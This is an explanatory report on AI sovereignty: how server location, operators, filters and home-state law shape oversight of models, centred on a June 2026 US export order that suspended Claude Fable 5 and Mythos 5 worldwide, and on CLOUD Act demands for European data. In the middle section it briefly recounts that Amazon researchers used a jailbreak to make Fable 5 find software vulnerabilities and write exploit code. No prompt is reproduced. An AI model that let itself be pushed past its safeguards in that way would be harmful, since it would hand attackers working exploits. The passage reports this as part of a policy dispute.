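# Does the location of AI servers change who can oversee a model?

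## What overseeing a model involves and what a server's location settles

When someone asks an AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT a question, the model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, which may be in another country. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Training, the long and expensive computation that comes first, produces the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. American companies develop most frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and a growing number of governments want the models their citizens and ministries use to run on domestic servers.

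Much of this effort is called "sovereign AI". Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, counted nearly 130 government-backed projects of this kind in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from roughly 40 in about 30 countries in 2024. Some train national models, and others secure computing capacity inside the country. Most states start with very little such capacity. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported a count of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centres), of which 132, in only 33 countries, had AI chips.

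A state that gets the servers becomes the host state. This gives it only limited power over the model, because most of what there is to control is outside the data center.

### One request from Paris

A lawyer in Paris might use a research assistant that their firm built on Claude. The firm has no copy of the model and rents access through Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several companies and opened in AWS's Paris region in April 2024 (AWS, 2024). Anthropic, the American company that trained Claude and decides its updates, is the developer. AWS runs the servers and is the operator. Eight layers shape what the lawyer reads.

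| Layer | What it does | Who can normally alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the question into an answer | The developer; with an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it |
| Post-training | A later stage of training that sets the model's manner and what it refuses | The developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the question, such as "cite French law only" | The law firm, as builder of the assistant |
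| Input and output filters | Separate programs that block a question or cut off an answer | The developer and the operator; the firm can add its own |
| Usage policy | Contract terms on what customers may do with the model | The developer and the operator |
| Account rules | Decide who gets which model, and who loses access | The operator and the developer |
| Logs | Record questions and answers | The operator, sometimes on the developer's terms |
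| Hardware | Chips, power and network connections | The operator, or the owner of the building |

France is not in the right-hand column. Its officials can act on most of these layers only by giving orders to someone listed there. The exception is the bottom row, where police can enter and unplug equipment themselves.

The filters and account rules between a model's weights and its users matter more than outsiders tend to expect. For Claude Fable 5, a frontier model that Anthropic released in June 2026, AWS distinguishes refusals that come before inference begins from refusals that cut an answer off partway. Harmful questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health go to a different model, Opus 4.8. AWS describes Claude Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without these limits, open only to a small group of vetted customers. An inspector who obtained the weights would therefore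 still not know what a user in Paris gets, because that also depends on a filter and an account rule.

Some of these rules apply wherever customers can buy the model. AWS (2026) noted that Anthropic had made the successor, Fable 5.1, a "Covered Model", a category with extra terms of this kind on data retention, safety review and access. The terms that determine who can read the lawyer's questions can also change within months, without any server having to move. AWS said at the June launch that customers of Fable 5 had to let their data leave AWS's systems so that Anthropic could look for patterns of misuse. By October, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself kept all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, its own staff might read what the filters flagged, and Anthropic received none of it. Some large customers had an exemption until the end of 2026. AWS's *Data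 retention* records that some developers make human review by AWS a condition of access to their models.

A request sent to a Paris address may also be processed elsewhere. AWS's *Regional availability by models* lists three kinds of routing that Bedrock customers can choose from: a request can stay in one region, move within a wider geography such as the EU, or go to any commercial region in the world. At the start of November 2026, a customer in the Paris region could use Claude Opus 5.5 only with EU-wide or global routing, and Fable 5.1 only with global routing. A customer in the London region could keep Opus 5.5 requests in London. AWS stores the retained traffic in the region that processed the request, so the lawyer's questions to Fable 5.1 could be stored outside Europe for a month.

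Other clouds have the same pattern. In June 2026, the only chat models that Microsoft sold by the token with processing fixed in France were older and smaller ones, GPT-4.1 mini and a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. The much newer GPT-5.5 was available from France, but its processing could happen anywhere in the EU. Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed* warns that some models have local processing in France or Germany while others run somewhere in the wider EU.

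### Five powers

Oversight of a model in use consists of five separate powers, and someone who has one does not automatically have the others.

- To inspect use, which means seeing what people ask and what the model answers. AWS staff can do this with flagged Fable 5.1 traffic.
- To test the model, by putting one's own questions to it under one's own conditions. A government laboratory does this when it checks whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen.
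- To change its behaviour. Anthropic did so when it diverted risky questions from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.
- To stop it. The US government used export controls to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, and service resumed on 1 July, as Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recounts.
- To keep it running against another's wish. A hospital that has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, can go on using it after the developer withdraws it.

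How well any of these works depends on who is resisting. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, sorted twenty mechanisms for governing inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and judged that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial use. That rating holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. These are mostly one researcher's judgements (a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five), but the overall pattern is hard to dispute, because a regulator who relies on the operator's logs needs the operator's cooperation.

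### Three grounds for a claim

A state needs a legal ground to order a company to use any of these powers on its behalf. In practice there are three: the machine is on its soil, the company is subject to its law, or the service reaches its people. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) traces these grounds to recognised principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its territory and conduct elsewhere that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. A state may also assert a claim over a company that stores its users' data.

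In the lawyer's case, France is the market state, where the developer offers the model, regardless of where the chips are. If the chips are in Paris, France is also the host state. If AWS sends the question to Stockholm, Sweden becomes the host state for the few seconds it takes to answer. With global routing, the host state can change from one question to the next, and France has no say in which country it will be. The home state, whose law governs Anthropic and AWS as companies, is the United States in all these cases.

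France therefore keeps its claim as a market state even if it loses the server. The EU's AI Act relies on this kind of claim, since it applies to developers who offer general-purpose models in the Union, wherever they run them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. As Ansari points out, that threshold does not count inference.

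The three grounds often point to different governments. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment value, and for 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI use. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the total value. The figures are rough. The researchers used investment value as a proxy for computing power, found no operator for projects worth 36% of the total, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building. Even so, about half of the foreign capacity they could price had an operator that the US government can give orders to.

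Richardson and colleagues note that whether a legal claim turns into control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

### What "local" can mean

Politicians and salespeople use "local" for at least four arrangements, and each leaves different things abroad.

Data residency, the weakest, is a promise that data will stay in a named country or region, sometimes only while stored. Microsoft keeps stored data in the customer's chosen geography under every plan, but under its global plans it may process prompts in any region where the model runs. According to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), European buyers in July 2026 could reach Claude through a Swedish address on Microsoft's cloud, but the inference could happen anywhere. The article also cites a consultant's report that a big Dutch bank had ruled the service out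 for that reason. A rule to store data locally also does not prevent a foreign company from accessing and managing them, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) stress in *Sovereign AI*.

Local operation means that people in the country, working for a company there, run the machines and control them day to day. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which requires the ability to see what the system is doing and control it. A regulator can talk to staff at a foreign firm's local branch, but the branch may take its instructions from headquarters.

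With local ownership, a domestic company or the state owns the building and the chips. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) lists what such a system may still need from abroad: model downloads, remote login services, software updates, encryption keys and payment systems. Any of these can fail or be withdrawn, leaving the owners with local hardware they cannot fully use.

Local possession of weights is rarer, and it is easy to confuse with having the weights physically nearby. In each region where Bedrock operates, AWS copies the developer's model software into accounts that its own service team owns and runs, one account per developer, as AWS's *Data protection* explains. The developer cannot enter those accounts. A copy of Claude can therefore sit on a disk in Germany without any German body being able to run it independently of AWS. Possession in the useful sense means having a copy that one can load and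 run without asking anybody. (Confidential computing, hardware protection that keeps weights unreadable to the machine's operator while in use, can withhold it even from the company that owns the machine.)

Cloud companies now sell mixtures of these arrangements as sovereign clouds. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* found that offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI increase domestic control over infrastructure, data and deployment, but often change the form of a country's dependence.

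### The case for hosting rules, and the doubt

The best argument for requiring local servers is that they make enforcement more practical. A regulator facing a company with no office, staff or equipment in the country can write letters and, in the end, try to block the service. If the servers are in the country, the regulator has a local entity to fine, equipment to seize, and engineers whom an investigator can question under penalty. Server operators also have relevant knowledge, and Richardson and colleagues cite earlier work proposing that operators keep records, verify that AI companies do what they promise, and help enforce the rules.

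Governments also want to keep sensitive data under domestic jurisdiction and to keep critical services running through a disruption, two of the pressures that Chavez finds across national programmes. Concern about disruption has grown. CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains* warns that a country that depends on foreign companies can have its access "conditioned, restricted, or revoked", and Chavez reports that European officials talk of a technology "kill switch". By his reading in February 2026, the American programme for exporting AI packages did not guarantee uninterrupted access.

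These benefits are real but uneven. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have staff and revenue in France whether or not a given model runs there, so a hosting rule adds little to a court's existing power to fine them. It adds much more against a company with no other presence in the country. Seizing machines stops the service on those machines, but an operator with global routing may be able to send the traffic elsewhere. Storing data domestically also does not put it beyond the CLOUD Act, the 2018 law that requires companies subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. For the most sensitive work, Chavez advises using an operator under domestic control, which is a condition on who runs the machines.

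The main doubt is that someone else decides the model's behaviour somewhere else. Post-training happens at the developer's premises, and the developer's policies arrive with the model. Chavez describes the American offer as sovereignty at the point of deployment: the partner country configures the system and sets rules for its use, while advanced chips, frontier models and cloud infrastructure remain American in origin or under American control. Singh and Sengupta, two researchers at the consultancy Accenture, build a version of the doubt into a formula. They score a country's control over models, M, from 0 to 1:

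M = 1 − e^(−a·x) + θ·D·C, with a ceiling of 1

Here x is direct spending on models, a is how well the country turns money into capacity, D is its control of data, C is its computing infrastructure, and θ is how strongly data and computing reinforce each other. Servers affect M only through the product D·C, so a country with no control of data gains nothing in M from buying more machines. This is an assumption rather than an estimate from evidence, but it is what a sceptic of hosting rules believes.

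Singh and Sengupta add that even a model that starts under national control can drift as updates, retraining on user feedback and links to outside services accumulate, unless somebody in the country can audit each change. A ministry that approved a model in March may be using a different one in June, even though it runs on the same chips in the same building.

A defender of hosting rules can answer that the ministry can now summon the local operator and tell it to refuse the update or get it changed. A developer that wants to keep its French customers may well comply, but it might comply for the same reason if its servers were in Ireland. Developers nearly always have customers in the states that host their servers, so it is hard to tell in the abstract whether a state's influence comes from the servers or the customers.

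## The June 2026 order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in every region

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take a working AI model off the market. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) notes that it had never done so before. The United States acted as Anthropic's home state. For more than two weeks nobody could use Fable 5, including customers whose requests ran on servers in Europe.

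### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less filtered counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Anthropic kept Mythos 5 for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing by early June. Rose, Rinke and Payne, in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, mention recipients in more than 15 countries, some of them in health care, power and water.

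European customers could get Fable 5 from machines in Europe. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists Stockholm as a region that can answer requests without sending them to another region. Customers in Paris, Frankfurt, London and four other European regions had to choose between having their requests routed within Europe or worldwide.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. He ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The order also covered foreigners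 living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also asked AWS to revoke access for "all users in all regions". According to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), AWS posted its notice at 01:26 UTC on 13 June, about four hours after Lutnick's letter arrived.

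### The security concern and Anthropic's answer

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

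*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. By his account, the export order was a last resort.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing new. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit. The company was more worried about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and nobody had found one for Fable 5. It had set its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and in its view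 the Amazon technique had only unblocked requests within that margin.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders could repeat the comparison because the rival models were on sale. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer that sued over the order, reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites press reports that some of the officials involved later came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). When pressed on whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department.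 On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better technical argument, but it had to switch the models off before arguing its case.

### How export law applied to a server in Stockholm

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences before companies send sensitive civilian technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. BIS normally publishes a proposal and takes comments before imposing a new restriction. It can skip those steps by sending an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, effective immediately. BIS had used such letters before, including to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licence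 decisions involve.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

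The order covered several kinds of transaction:

- An export, which means sending the model out of the United States.
- A re-export, from one foreign country to another.
- A transfer within a single foreign country.
- A "deemed export", where a company releases technology to a foreigner on American soil and the law treats this as a shipment to that person's home country.

A foreign person here is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and any company not incorporated in the United States.

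On Commerce's reading, Anthropic needed a licence to give a French engineer access to Fable 5, whether the engineer used it from Paris through a server in Virginia or Stockholm, or from an office in Boston. Commerce based the requirement on the nationality of the person receiving access, so moving the server would not change it.

A foreign server may even have strengthened Commerce's legal position. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the cleanest fit for export law, since they are the technology itself. If AWS answered Fable 5 requests in Stockholm without passing them on, it had a copy of the weights in Sweden, and putting a copy there is an export in the most traditional sense. Rozenshtein also says a control on weights would not affect ordinary users because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and Reddie likewise places them inside the United States, but neither account quite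 fits Fable 5 if there was a copy in Sweden. That copy had presumably left before Lutnick wrote, so the order did not make the first shipment unlawful, but sending a new or updated copy would have needed a licence.

Commerce's case is weakest on whether using a model remotely counts as an export. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, and they were still on its website in June. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the power was missing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. The rules on deemed exports cover source code, which programmers write, but exclude object code, the version a computer executes, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source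 code from it. A user of Fable 5 sees even less, only the model's answers to prompts. Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone collects huge numbers of a model's answers and trains another model on them. But if the possibility of reconstruction does not bring object code under the rule, it is hard to see why it should bring in a chatbot's answers.

Anthropic chose to negotiate, and no court settled the matter. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped its suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

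Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues that American law also had a gap, because the administration wanted the models offline for everyone and had no ready legal way to do it. According to press accounts, it first asked for a voluntary withdrawal covering all users. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad, the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, and no agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act on a drug. Export control was quick, but it applies to foreigners. It took down the American service too only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign.

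A second order may not cut off every user. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to allow it to collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic uses that information to build a working check, a future order could cut off a French engineer while an American colleague in the same office keeps access, and fewer American customers would have a reason to object.

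### The terms of the return

The first relaxation came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included over 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 stayed off. A French engineer at an American company on the list could use Mythos 5 again, but a security team at a French hospital could not. Here too, access depended on Washington's list, regardless of where the servers were.

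On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services from 1 July, and customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft regained it soon after, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. Some foreign members of Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners.

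In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded what Anthropic had promised: to search for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with officials on standards and procedures for releasing these models and later ones. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

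Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give designated US agencies early access to the model and its safeguards so that they can test both before release. It will assign technical staff to help them and set aside computing power for government testing and research. When it finds a significant jailbreak, it will notify officials and share the new safeguards for testing. It will also show them its threat reports before publication. The dispute was about the power to stop a model, but it left the US government better able to test future models, which is another of the five powers.

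The government also got a change in the model's behaviour. Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company announced no separate version for other countries, so a programmer in Lyon who asks Fable 5 to fix an ordinary bug is now more likely to get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8.

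The French government had no part in that trade-off, and neither did any other government outside the United States, judging by the published accounts. Anthropic says it worked on the fix with US officials and partners including Amazon. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Anthropic does not mention it in the negotiations after the order. Christakis thinks European politicians misread the episode, but still faults the US government for not consulting or even notifying its allies.

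Export control has since worked as a threat as well. In late June, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they stay out of the supposedly voluntary system of pre-release review. A developer who expects such a letter has good reason to clear a release with the government first, and that clearance then determines when and on what terms foreign customers get the model.

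### What the allies asked for

European politicians mostly responded by calling for models and computing power of their own. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia and Singapore. Nolan (2026) collected these and many similar statements in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* within four days of the order.

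G7 leaders meeting in Evian from 15 to 17 June discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models so that they could strengthen their cyber defences. Much of the discussion took place with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner, according to Rose and colleagues' diplomatic sources. The European Union was already seeking access to Mythos to study it. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment. Stargardter, in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reports that Macron expected progress within weeks, and that the leaders asked officials in their joint statement to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets.

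Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" nine days later, but for organisations in the United States. There is little sign that the summit brought the models back. Anthropic's negotiations and its new classifier are enough to explain the timing, although Macron's point may have helped, since Washington had its own reasons to fear a loss of confidence in American AI. Chavez reads the allies' request as an admission that they want dependable access more than they want to leave. He proposes that Washington bind itself to rules for cutting off an ally. It would have to state its grounds, give notice and a chance to fix the problem except in narrowly defined emergencies, use the narrowest restriction that meets the concern, and continue service for systems on which essential public services rely. He acknowledges that a later administration can erase such a promise overnight unless Congress writes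 it into law.

Commentators disagreed about whether the shutdown should be called a "kill switch". The French MP Philippe Latombe said it refuted everyone who had claimed that Washington would never order a general disruption of digital services against Europe. Christakis replies that the order was not aimed at Europe, since Americans lost the models too. He is probably right about the motive, but a hospital that had built Fable 5 into its work lost it either way, and a state's continuity plans have to account for what its supplier's government can do.

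Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, and that access to them is a privilege the producing state can withdraw in days, without notice and regardless of alliances. They do not think most states can avoid this dependence by training their own models, because the cost of training at the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power. They also acknowledge that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions. They recommend several partial remedies, including negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models as a hedge, and what they call sovereignty at the level of inference, meaning domestic control over where and how models run.

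### Would a European copy have kept running?

The June shutdown is a fair test of the last of these remedies, at least in the form that cloud companies sell most widely. Fable 5 had servers in Europe, but it was switched off there too. AWS's notice covered all regions, and the news reports and legal commentaries mention no European deployment that stayed up. They also don't mention a sovereign cloud running either model or a European operator with its own copy of the weights, so we can only infer how the order would affect those arrangements.

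| Arrangement in Europe | Effect of the order | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in an ordinary AWS region, such as Stockholm | Stopped within hours | Documented, in AWS's notice |
| Fable 5 in a sovereign cloud with local staff, where Anthropic or an American operator still controls access | Would almost certainly have stopped | Inferred from US jurisdiction over both companies |
| Fable 5 run by a European company with a usable copy of the weights | Could have kept answering, under growing legal and practical pressure | Inferred; no such copy is publicly known |
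| An open-weight model already downloaded | Unaffected | The order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

Chavez thinks a sovereign cloud's local staff, separate governance and customer-held encryption keys can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give a partner grounds to challenge it, but cannot stop it. Slowing a cutoff helps less when the whole process takes four hours on a Friday night. The US government can also use the same power in other ways, such as the sanctions that put the International Criminal Court's email at risk.

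If a European company had held its own copy of the weights, nobody in Washington or San Francisco could have switched the model off remotely, unless Anthropic had built in a licence check or kept the weights locked with confidential computing. The company would also have had some legal room, since Lutnick had addressed his order to Anthropic. But Commerce claims authority over American technology after it has left the country, which is why the letter covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Commerce could have sent the company a separate letter or threatened its supply of American chips and software. Anthropic's contract would probably also have required the company to stop using the model. Whether the company would have held out for eighteen days depends on its exposure to the United States and on how firmly its own government supported it.

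A company that refused to comply would have kept running the June version, without the new classifier. Its filter would still have been vulnerable to the Amazon technique, and it would also have needed a copy of Opus 4.8 to send blocked questions to. This hardly matters if Anthropic is right about the jailbreak, but if Sacks is right, the state that had secured the power to keep Fable 5 running would also have had to decide, very quickly and with its own experts, whether to do so.

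Open weights avoid most of these difficulties because, as Reddie observes, nobody can in practice contain a model once its developer has published it. But relying on them means giving up some capability. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model announced in July 2026. In a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. On a benchmark of 41 recent vulnerabilities in a browser engine, it never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which the best closed models managed for about 20. However, the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary European customer of Fable 5, whose cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 whenever the filters catch them, never had access to the full advantage.

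## US legal demands for data held on European servers

The June 2026 order interrupted a service. US law can also compel a company to hand over what its customers have written or stored. Chavez calls this power the "long arm" to distinguish it from the kill switch. The long arm gives those overseeing AI one way to inspect how it is used. Microsoft has been fighting over such demands since 2013, and for a short time during that dispute, a server's location limited what US investigators could get.

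### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails from its data centre in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant has no force in Ireland and that prosecutors should ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty. The Justice Department answered that nobody had to go to Ireland, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from a computer in the United States.

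The government won in the lower court, but in July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft. It held that the law behind the warrant, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, protects the privacy of stored messages, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where the messages were. Some judges elsewhere in the country rejected this reasoning when Google relied on it. Google's systems automatically split up customers' files and moved the pieces between countries, so a rule based on location would have made a warrant's reach depend on where a file happened to be that day. The same problem would arise for AI requests under global routing.

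The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled it the following month by passing the CLOUD Act as part of a spending bill. One sentence that the act added to the 1986 law ended the protection the server's location had given the emails for about twenty months. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant for the same emails, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

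A demand for data stored abroad goes through roughly these steps:

1. An investigator obtains a warrant or other legal order. Reading the content of messages or files normally takes a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause that the data contain evidence of a crime. Names, payment details and connection records take less, sometimes only a subpoena.
2. The investigator serves the order on a provider subject to US jurisdiction. The provider must disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", in the legal phrase that Microsoft quotes, wherever the data are.
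3. The provider's lawyers examine the demand. They can reject a defective one, try to redirect the investigator to the customer, or ask a court to narrow or cancel it.
4. A judge may forbid the provider to tell the customer.
5. If the provider loses, it hands over the data or risks being held in contempt of court.

The reach of US legal demands depends largely on what counts as "control" of data. An American parent company that can get files from its German subsidiary just by asking probably controls them, so a local subsidiary is weak protection by itself. Anthony (2026), in *Scientific simulation meets AI sovereignty and the CLOUD Act*, reports on a buyer's guide that graded seven large cloud companies. The guide's lead analyst said that most of them easily get the location of their data centres right, but the guide found that none had an answer to the CLOUD Act.

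A provider can object that disclosure would break another country's law, but the Act's procedure for this is narrow. It applies only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and if disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act. Only Britain and Australia have such agreements in force. For data in France, the provider has to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which a judge weighs the interests of both countries and may still order disclosure. EU data protection law generally recognises a foreign court's order to hand over personal data only if the order rests on an international agreement such as a treaty. A company may therefore have to break either American or European law.

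### Microsoft under oath and in its reports

On 10 June 2025 French senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether the company would ever pass French data to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He replied that he could not guarantee under oath that it would not. According to heise's *Not sovereign*, he added that this had never happened, but that Microsoft can refuse unfounded requests but must comply with valid ones. It wants to inform affected customers but must first ask the US authorities for permission.

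A report by French senators, summarised in the Sénat's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, criticised the state for hosting its health data platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud, an arrangement that was supposed to last two years and had lasted about six. The senators called the hosting a clear error, "if not a political failing", because Microsoft is subject to American law, and recommended moving the platform to a host outside the reach of such laws.

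In May 2026 a committee of the French National Assembly questioned Microsoft, Google and AWS together, again under oath. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, repeatedly asking whether the companies would have to hand over French data once a judge had upheld an American demand. Only Google's representative answered plainly, saying that Google cooperates with both American and French judges. AWS's Arnaud David called the question hypothetical because, he said, AWS had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States.

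Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said that legal and technical obstacles reduced the possibility of disclosure almost to nothing. She said Microsoft had never disclosed data from European public administrations and had disclosed data from private companies in one case in three years. She also said that Microsoft's contracts commit it to respect EU law "in all cases and without exception". If an American court ordered a disclosure that EU law forbids, Microsoft could not both keep that promise and do what Carniaux had described.

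Microsoft's own reports allow a partial check on the "one case". They count organisations that usually have more than 50 paid user accounts.

| Report | Requests worldwide for organisations' data | Non-US organisations with data stored abroad whose content went to US law enforcement | Of these, in the EU or its EFTA neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first half of 2024 | 166 | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft, second half of 2024 | 173 | 5 | 0 |
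| Microsoft, first half of 2025 | 168 | 5 | 1 |
| Microsoft, second half of 2025 | 190 | 3 | 1 |

That makes 14 organisations in two years, or slightly fewer if any appear twice, and two European cases. De Bilbao's figure is too low unless she meant only French companies or left out the latest report. The European customer in the first half of 2025 was a contractor to the US government. Microsoft has not published comparable information about the other European case.

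Microsoft's *CLOUD Act What it is and is not* reports that disclosures of foreign organisations' content equal 0.008% of all the demands the company receives. But organisations account for less than 0.7% of those demands, so this percentage would be tiny almost regardless of how Microsoft treated them. The disclosures equal 2% of the 697 requests in the table. Private individuals are more exposed. In the first half of 2024, US authorities served 52 warrants for consumers' content stored outside the United States.

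It would therefore be a mistake to treat the risk to a European company as either imaginary or routine, at least in criminal cases.

### Section 702 after its lapse

These counts leave out national security orders. Intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write procedures for choosing targets and handling the results. A special court approves the procedures for up to a year, and the government then directs communications companies to help. No judge reviews individual targets, and the government does not have to suspect them of a crime. According to Michigan Public (2026), the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year this way.

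Companies can publish the number of such orders only in broad ranges. Google's representative told the French deputies that Google's report gives a range of 0 to 500 and that its French staff don't know a more precise figure. David said that AWS's count of zero included secret demands. The committee's chair, Philippe Latombe, replied that he did not see how a company could give an exact figure for them.

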